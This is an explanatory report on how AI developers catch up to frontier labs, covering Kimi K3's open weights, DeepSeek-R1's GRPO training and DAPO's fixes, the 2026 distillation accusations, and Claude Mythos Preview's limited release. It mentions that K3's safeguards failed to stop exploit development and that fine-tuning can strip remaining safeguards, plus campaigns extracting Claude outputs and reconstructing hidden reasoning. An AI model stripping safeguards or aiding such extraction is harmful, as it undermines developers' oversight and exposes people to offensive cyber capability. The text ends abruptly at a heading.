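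It is hard to tell when K3's release will have helped another developer train a model equal to it. Anthropic and OpenAI were already ahead of K3, and Taboga notes that Anthropic overtook it again a few days later with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 must have been in development long before K3 was released, so its release date can't be used to judge what K3's disclosure contributed. The developers who could benefit most are those that trail Moonshot, and they may decide that their money is better spent adapting K3 than training a rival.

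Weights can help a little with the third lag. Anyone who has the weights can generate unlimited training data from them without an API provider noticing or cutting off access, and can examine the network's internals directly. A follower can also skip training from scratch, as Cursor did with K2.5. But it then depends on someone else to release the next base model, because continuing K2.5's training doesn't give a company the data or experience to build K2.5's successor.

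### Why weights cannot be recalled

Anyone who has a weight file can copy it, and the copy works without any connection to the developer. Meta could ask websites to remove LLaMA, but it couldn't delete the copies on people's own computers. The Stanford group took down Alpaca's public demo about a week after launching it, citing hosting costs and the model's tendency to produce false or offensive text. The dataset and training code stayed online, so anyone with LLaMA's weights could train another Alpaca.

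Moonshot gave up the same control on 27 July. Eight days earlier it had been able to stop new subscriptions with an announcement. It can still do that for its own service and sue a company that breaks the licence, but neither removes the model from anyone's server. Governments have the same problem. Chinese rules cover public AI services within the country, but Commey points out that they provide no way to recall copies held abroad.

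This also means that a developer cannot fix mistakes in copies that others have already downloaded. CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) or from carrying out offensive operations in the tests. Moonshot could correct this on its own servers by retraining the model or blocking such requests, but the copies that people downloaded in July will keep behaving as they did unless their owners change them. Owners who want fewer safeguards can remove the remaining ones by fine-tuning.

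## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: a hidden method, then a published one

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It hid the model's raw reasoning and described the training only in outline. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, 130 days later, with its weights and a paper on the method. Other researchers got the method working on a small scale within days. But because the paper left out important details, about two months passed before anyone published a full recipe that matched one of DeepSeek's own experiments.

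### What a reasoning model does

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Users could already get a little of this from older models by telling them to "think step by step". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison suggests thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. OpenAI added reinforcement learning on the chains, which strengthened useful behaviours such as checking a result or dropping an approach that wasn't working.

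The gains were largest on problems that take many steps. On the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt at each, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, then unreleased, solved 74.4%.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) doesn't describe the training data, the algorithm or how OpenAI scored the model's attempts. A competitor could still learn a fair amount from it:

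- Large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and OpenAI called the process "highly data-efficient".
- More computation raised scores at two separate points. o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI trained it for longer, and also as the finished model spent longer on each problem. OpenAI plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the compute.
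- Trying a problem many times helped too. o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000.
- OpenAI printed o1-preview's full reasoning on a handful of problems, so readers could see what a useful chain of thought looked like.

From this, competitors knew what to aim for, but several methods could have worked. Researchers had already been trying explicit search through possible reasoning steps and using a second model to grade each step. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that OpenAI had taken a simpler approach, using reinforcement learning to make the model search within its own chain of thought. That was an inference, so a company deciding where to spend its compute couldn't be sure of it.

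Apart from those samples, users saw only a model-written summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said it hid the raw chains partly so that it could monitor reasoning it hadn't trained to look acceptable, but it also cited user experience and "competitive advantage." The raw chains would have been excellent training data for a rival.

### The first followers

| Date | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview | Who could get the weights |
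|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | Nobody outside |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 76 | Anyone |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 | Nobody outside |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | Anyone |

DeepSeek (2024) reported that its preview matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems. DeepSeek let users read the reasoning as the model produced it. It also reproduced OpenAI's finding that accuracy rises with time spent per problem. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the preview scored 21% on AIME when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens and 66.7% when it used more than 100,000. A forum post from the day of the launch, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, judged the preview weaker than o1-preview outside maths and coding. Its writer had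 thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

Alibaba's QwQ model has 32.5 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities*. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called it "clearly inspired by" o1. By DeepSeek's later figures, it scored 50.0% on AIME, a maths competition, beating o1-preview, but only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where o1-preview scored 73.3%. A downloadable model that matched o1-preview at competition maths was therefore available after 76 days, but one that was comparable across more subjects came only with R1. SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model* (2024) covered Google's entry on the day it was released. It was a version of a mid-range model that Google had launched earlier that month.

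These lags are much shorter than the nine to twelve months that rivals needed to match GPT-4, probably in large part because this step was cheap. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a model it had already trained, and later reported that the extra training took 147,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000, about 5% of the reported cost of V3's final training run. The figure leaves out failed experiments, but any company with a strong base model could afford a run of that size.

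### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's 17 December 2024 version of o1. OpenAI reported the o1-preview scores below.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 (December) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 85.5% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 92.3% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
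| Aider (code editing) | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in maths, leading on AIME by less than one problem. It was well behind o1 in factual recall and scored slightly below even o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble using the o1 API from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. In a more independent comparison on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after an adjustment for style. The gap between open-weight and closed models across many benchmarks was narrowest around this time.

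R1's lag behind the full o1 depends on the starting date. OpenAI first reported scores for the full o1 on 12 September, 130 days before R1, but did not release the model until 5 December, according to *Test-time compute*. R1 came out 46 days after that release.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked examples. The training repeated the following steps:

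1. The model received a question with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem, and an instruction to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. It produced several answers to the same question.
3. A program scored each one. For maths it compared the final result with the known solution, and for code it ran a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer.
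4. DeepSeek compared each answer's score with the rest of its group.
5. Training then made the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable, with a limit on how much any single update could change.

Researchers call scores of this kind verifiable rewards. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score answers because, over a long training run, a model tends to find incorrect answers that the network scores highly.

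The comparison within each group comes from an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training favours it, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, which gives

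$$A_1 = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx 1.73, \qquad A_2 = A_3 = A_4 = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers are rare. When all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

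The usual alternative, an algorithm called PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it uses the group's mean score instead. DeepSeek later reported that PPO came close to GRPO on a maths test after careful tuning, so choosing GRPO mainly saved money and effort.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers also grew much longer and began to include second thoughts and corrections, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either. But the reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, so DeepSeek made R1 in four stages:

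1. It fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable chains of thought.
2. It ran the same reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many more questions and kept the correct, readable answers, about 600,000 in all. It added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, then fine-tuned V3 afresh on the whole set.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, which also trained the model to be helpful and harmless.

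### Parallel development or imitation?

DeepSeek was working on related methods well before OpenAI announced o1-preview. It had introduced the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. So by the time of the announcement it already had experience of using the algorithm on maths, and it had a strong base model soon afterwards.

DeepSeek also learned from OpenAI. Its R1 paper credits the o1 models with being the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, and says that no earlier approach had matched their general performance. DeepSeek had tried some of those approaches itself. A model that graded individual steps was hard to train reliably and easy to exploit. Tree search, which had worked for the Go program AlphaGo, worked poorly because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game. A fuller account from OpenAI might have spared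 DeepSeek some of this work. By describing these failures, DeepSeek spared later developers some of the same work.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows when it began the work, and the 69 days to its first preview fit either explanation. R1-Zero, a larger project than the preview, trained for about 198 hours on 512 chips, so a well-prepared team could have made several attempts in that time. Most likely DeepSeek already had the tools, and o1 prompted it to use them on long chains of thought at scale.

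Some people suspected that DeepSeek had copied o1 by training on its outputs. OpenAI said in late January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but published no details. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so copying it directly would have been difficult. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning needed only questions and a way to check the answers. Other groups later got large gains from the same method without using o1.

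R1 may still have benefited from OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The first version of the R1 paper says that some of the early examples came from "directly prompting models", which it doesn't name. A later version describes generating them with R1-Zero and rewriting them with V3. OpenAI's outputs may therefore have made the base model somewhat better, but they are a poor explanation for how it learned to reason.

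### What followed R1

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to train on its outputs. The same day, it published six smaller models that it had made this way, by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. The 7-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, beat o1-preview on AIME with a score of 55.5%. It scored 49.1% on GPQA Diamond, far behind o1-preview.

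DeepSeek also compared how useful R1's outputs and its training method were for improving another model. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and another on examples generated by R1.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's examples | 72.6% | 62.1% |

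For a developer with a model of this size, a stronger model's reasoning was much more useful than its training method. This is good evidence that OpenAI protected something valuable when it hid o1's chains of thought. But a follower can't use a leader's outputs in this way to discover anything the leader hasn't, and DeepSeek expected further progress to still require larger models and more reinforcement learning.

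Small reproductions of the method appeared within days. On 24 January, four days after R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero. Pan and colleagues had applied R1-Zero's method to a 3-billion-parameter model playing Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check them, for less than $30 of compute, although a model with half a billion parameters did not. TinyZero confirmed that the basic method worked outside DeepSeek, but its model could play only one number game and was far less capable than R1.

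Hugging Face announced a more ambitious project, Open-R1, on 28 January. DeepSeek had released neither its training code nor its data, and Hugging Face planned to rebuild both in three steps: copy the distilled models, reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and then run the whole sequence of training stages. Hugging Face completed the first step on 26 May, 126 days after R1's release, with a 7-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's. The model was trained on 350,000 solutions that R1 had generated, so even this step relied on R1's weights as well as the paper.

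Alibaba released QwQ-32B on 5 March, 44 days after R1. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, quotes Alibaba's claim that the model performs comparably to R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. But Alibaba had published its own reasoning model nearly two months before R1, so much of the work on QwQ-32B was probably already under way when R1 came out.

### What the paper left out

The clearest evidence about the missing details comes from *DAPO* (2025), which researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published on 17 March, 56 days after R1. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, the model DeepSeek had used in its comparison, and applied GRPO as published. They got 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had got 47%. They then added a series of changes, one on top of another:

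| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + let improbable words gain probability faster | 38% |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight, so long answers count for more | 42% |
| + replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

Most of these changes fix problems that are hard to foresee from the formula. GRPO usually limits each update to a 20% relative change in a token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can still rise as far as 1, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Unusual ideas therefore become more likely very slowly, and the model's answers to a question soon become almost identical, which leaves little to compare. The team raised the upper limit to 28%. The last change replaces groups of answers in which every advantage is zero.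 These groups become more common as the model improves, because it gets more questions right every time, and the computing spent on them is wasted.

The finished system beat DeepSeek's result with half as many training steps, and the team published its code and data. The team noted that other groups had also struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results, and suggested that the R1 paper had omitted critical details. The 17-point shortfall can't be attributed to those details alone, because the training data also differed. DeepSeek had used maths, coding and science questions, while the DAPO team used 17,000 maths problems. The size of each gain in the table also depends on the order in which the team made the changes.

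DeepSeek later filled in many of the gaps in a much longer version of its paper. For the 32-billion-parameter experiment, the longer version lists the learning rate, the number of answers per question (16) and the maximum answer length (32,768 tokens). It also explains that DeepSeek adjusted how it applied GRPO's penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could keep moving away from its starting point. The first version gives the formula for the penalty but doesn't mention the replacement. The DAPO team had dropped the penalty altogether, which suggests that followers needed to know about the problem more than they needed DeepSeek's solution.

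DAPO reproduced one of DeepSeek's smaller experiments, on one maths exam, not R1 itself. For that narrower goal, the published method was enough for a well-equipped team to make up for what it left out in eight weeks. The team didn't need R1's weights or outputs, but it did need the weights of Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had released in September 2024, a week after OpenAI announced o1-preview.

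## The distillation disputes of 2026: training on a rival's outputs

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 showed that a small model can gain more from training on a stronger model's written reasoning than from being trained with the stronger model's method. Customers who buy access to a model receive its outputs, so selling access could help rivals catch up even if the developer publishes no method and releases no weights. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese developers of training on American models' outputs on a very large scale. There is strong evidence that they did, but much less evidence about how far behind they would be otherwise.

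### What a student learns from text alone

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who developed distillation at Google in 2015, had the student match all of the teacher's probabilities. At each position in the text, training reduces

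$$\text{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the student's. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly.

A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the tokens the model picks. Suppose that after "the shop is", this teacher model gives "closed" a probability of 60%, "shut" 30% and "open" 10%. A student model trained on these probabilities learns from one sentence that "closed" and "shut" are nearly interchangeable and "open" is less likely. If the student is trained only on the text, it gets one of the three words, and training makes that word more probable. Over many samples it moves towards the same probabilities, but it needs many more examples than a student trained on the probabilities themselves.

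Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that strict distillation is impossible through an API. He argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for what followers do.

Larger students seem to lose less from not having the probabilities. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how many points students of four sizes gained from matching the probabilities, using the formula above with $p$ and $q$ swapped.

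| Student's parameters | OlympiadBench (maths) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +4.30 | +3.66 |
| 1.7 billion | +2.58 | +2.44 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | +1.83 |
| 8 billion | −1.03 | +0.61 |

Frontier developers train models hundreds of times larger than the largest of these, so if the trend continues, they lose very little by seeing only text. Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle, because the answer to a maths problem may be a single number while the working behind it runs to thousands of words.

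### How much ability passes to the student

In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much more than its knowledge or problem-solving ability. Those models started from weak base models and learned from mostly short answers. By 2025, base models were much better, and some of the models used to generate training data wrote out long chains of thought.

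Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this newer combination in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. They collected 59,000 questions, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate reasoning and answers for them, and picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented. They then fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on these, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, only one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000.

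A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics. Most likely, Qwen2.5 had already learned the mathematics, and the examples taught it to use that knowledge over a long solution. This fits the 2023 result, since in both studies the student's ability came mainly from its base model. Unlike the base model in the 2023 study, the one used in 2025 had a lot of unused ability.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) used a much weaker student, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and three commercial teachers. GSM8K's school-level word problems are much easier than the problems in MATH.

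| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The large gain on GSM8K probably overstates what the model learned, because a starting score below 1% suggests that the untrained model mostly failed to give its answers in the expected form. Meta reported about 78% for its own fine-tuned version. On MATH, training on the teachers' reasoning added only one to five points over training on answers alone. A small student model evidently can't learn much from a frontier model about solving hard problems.

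Long agentic tasks, such as fixing software, are closer to what developers now compete on. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let a student model consult a stronger teacher that could reply only in text, then tested the student without it. The student scored 59.8 with the full method, 55.4 when it only imitated the teacher's responses, and 52.1 when it learned only from its own successful attempts. The teacher therefore added 7.7 points, more than half of which depended on using its advice to judge the student's own attempts.

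These experiments show that a model can gain real ability from training on outputs obtained through hosted access to another model. They are less informative about a company like Moonshot, because the student models were far weaker than their teachers and had much more to learn. A developer a few months behind the leader already has a strong model of its own, so it may gain less from a teacher's outputs.

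### Hiding or altering the reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from the start. Google at first showed Gemini's raw reasoning, which let the s1 team use it, and later replaced it with summaries. Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason.

Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. In *The Distillation Game*, students learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned a fair amount. A follower can also try to reconstruct what the teacher withheld. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained one student on the visible answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and another on the same answers with reconstructed reasoning added. The second scored 8.93 points higher on GSM8K and 6.40 points higher on MATH-500. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the real reasoning's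 value the reconstruction recovered, because they don't have Luna's real reasoning to compare it against.

A developer can also alter the reasoning it shows. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) changed how a teacher model's words are selected so that its reasoning became worse training material while most of its answers stayed correct. Stronger protection made the teacher somewhat less accurate. Anthropic is developing safeguards with the same aim and says they shouldn't degrade the service for legitimate customers. That will be difficult, because clear and complete reasoning helps customers for much the same reason it helps train a student model.

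### The accusations

Complaints about distillation began before R1. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's API in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI set out its complaint in a letter to a congressional committee, and Google reported similar attempts against Gemini.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) was the most detailed of these disclosures. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers. Anthropic added a fourth, Alibaba, in June. The figures for Alibaba appear in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from SCSP, a US think tank concerned with technological competition.

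| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says they targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

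Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba. This period overlaps with the one covered by the June figure, so the two totals shouldn't be added together. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on the replies.

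These are Anthropic's own counts, and SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic sells a competing product and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, which it says the campaigns undermine. It also had to judge which exchanges were distillation, because engineers at these companies might also use Claude for ordinary programming. But Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers and that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a Georgetown University research centre, also thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

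The US government took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign developers were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill US models. He also argued that the resulting models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Particle News' *White House accuses China of industrial-scale distillation to copy US AI models* reports that the Chinese Embassy called the allegations baseless.

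On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that, according to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also described distillation as central to how these companies develop models.

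### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot's official position remains unclear, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, replied the next day. Xian dated Fable 5's public release to 1 July and K3's to 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 instead puts Fable 5's launch 37 days before K3's.

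Either interval is too short for Moonshot to have trained K3 from scratch on Fable 5's outputs, but long enough to fine-tune an almost finished model, which can take days or even hours. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models for much longer, as Anthropic had alleged in February. Xian's reply therefore rules out that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5, but not that Fable 5 improved it.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that one distillation case since December 2025 had involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This makes it more plausible that some developer trained on Fable 5's outputs, but it doesn't show how much any such training helped.

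Shen reports that several of Moonshot's defenders called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Toner describes distillation by a competitor as a breach of the terms of service, which is a matter of contract, but whether it is theft doesn't affect how many months it saves the competitor.

### How much of the catching up it explains

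The number of tokens is fairly easy to estimate. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so for MiniMax and Moonshot together

$$16.4 \text{ million} \times 10{,}000 = 164 \text{ billion}, \qquad 16.4 \text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 410 \text{ billion}$$

Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had about 20 billion tokens, and DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to distil R1 into its smaller models. MiniMax, which accounts for most of the exchanges, therefore had plenty of data to improve a model. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

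But volume is a crude guide, as Lambert himself says. The s1 team got a large improvement from 1,000 examples, while other researchers have found that training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to express the benefit of distillation as a saving in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI asks whether followers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage through their own research, by copying the leaders' ideas, or by training on the leaders' outputs. It doubts that research or copying ideas favours followers much, because the leaders also employ excellent researchers and can copy published ideas. Distillation does favour followers, because only they have a stronger model to learn from.

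Epoch AI's guess is that distillation saves a follower several times its compute, but probably not ten times. It draws on three pieces of evidence:

- Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's outputs did as well on MATH as models with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond the saving was only several-fold, so a single benchmark can be very misleading.
- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit.
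- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, yet users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests of factual recall.

The first example bears more directly on hosted access than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI assumes that the Qwen students had R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes fine-tuning them on generated text. The other two examples are weaker evidence because one measures training data and the other model size, and neither converts easily into compute. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy.

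Lambert sees distillation as a way to buy compute. A company that has money but can't get enough chips can pay for outputs from someone else's chips. But he doesn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese models' later training. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses most of its compute to generate the model's own attempts, and another model's attempts can't replace them.

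*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the US developer Zyphra, goes further and argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning, where the real gains come from. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without that starting point, though less efficiently. Chinese developers could hire experts to write worked solutions, as American ones already do through companies such as Scale and Mercor. They prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. Zyphra distils other developers' models too, so the writer knows the practice well but has some interest in defending it.

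This argument is convincing about examples to imitate, but a teacher model can also help with the reinforcement learning itself. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which supplies the reward. It also reports that distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. The Zyphra researcher acknowledges that varied tasks and reliable scoring are among the main bottlenecks. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek could have used Claude's grades in a live training run, given how it accessed the model, but a developer could have Claude grade answers in advance.

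People who want to restrict distillation tend to give larger estimates of its effect. Anthropic says that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a LessWrong post from December, separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training tasks and distillation. The post singles out distillation because it has a "plausibly significant influence" and is relatively easy to address. That is a good reason to work on distillation first, but it isn't evidence that distillation contributes more than smuggled chips do.

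SCSP also treats distillation as a major threat to the American lead, but acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmarks can't separate these from the effects of distillation. In SCSP's chart, the gap between the best US and Chinese models on Epoch AI's combined index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies date the extraction campaigns from late 2024, after most of the narrowing had happened, so those campaigns can't explain most of it, though followers may have distilled earlier without anyone noticing.

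Distillation probably saves followers a useful amount of compute and time in the later stages of training, but it is probably not the main reason they keep up. Toner similarly calls it unlikely to be the sole or even primary factor. Cloutier and colleagues treat it as one aid among several. In their account, followers work out what a leader's main advance was and rebuild it, and distillation speeds this up.

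### What data would settle it

The most informative experiment would take two copies of a large base model, train one with a stronger model's outputs and the other without them, and then put both through the same reinforcement learning. Distillation would be a convenience if the second copy needed only slightly more compute to reach the same level, and essential if it never reached it. The accused developers could run this experiment but have little reason to publish the result. An American developer could run it with its own newest model as the teacher and an older one as the student.

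Anthropic's logs record which skills each developer targeted and when, so an outside auditor could also use them to check whether MiniMax's next model improved more in agentic coding than in skills MiniMax hadn't asked Claude about. The comparison would be imperfect, because a company collects data on the skills it is already working hard to improve.

Some researchers check whether a model's writing repeats words and phrases that another model uses unusually often, which may be a sign that it was trained on the other model's outputs. This evidence suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's at some point. But Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give such evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Shared phrases can at most show where some of the training text came from. A breakdown of each model's training data by source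 would show this directly, but none of the accused companies has published one.

Cutting off access would be another kind of test, but a misleading one if only one company did it. Chinese developers also distil from one another and can download strong open-weight models. In Commey's model of competing routes, closing one route adds little delay while similar ones stay open. If Anthropic alone blocked every distiller and Chinese progress continued at the same pace, Claude's outputs could have contributed little, or the developers could have switched to distilling another model.

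## Claude Mythos Preview (2026): announced to all, open to few

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, and offered it to only about 50 organisations. Restricted access should make distillation much harder, because outsiders can't query the model. But within weeks, OpenAI released a publicly available model that scored about as well in the first independent tests. Developers of open-weight models took roughly five to seven months to reach a similar level.

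### What Anthropic published and withheld

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access so they could find and fix security flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage.

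Everyone else got a description of what the model could do. Anthropic published test scores and said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave details of a few that maintainers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash lets Anthropic prove later that it had written the document by April, without revealing the contents now.

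Anthropic kept the weights private and did not explain how to train such a model, but it did disclose that the model's cybersecurity skills came from its general strength in coding and reasoning. A competitor could infer that it might get similar skills just by continuing to improve its own coding models.

Anthropic wrote that, at the current rate of progress, "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It restricted access to give defenders a head start while it developed safeguards that would let it offer similar models more widely.

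### The first match

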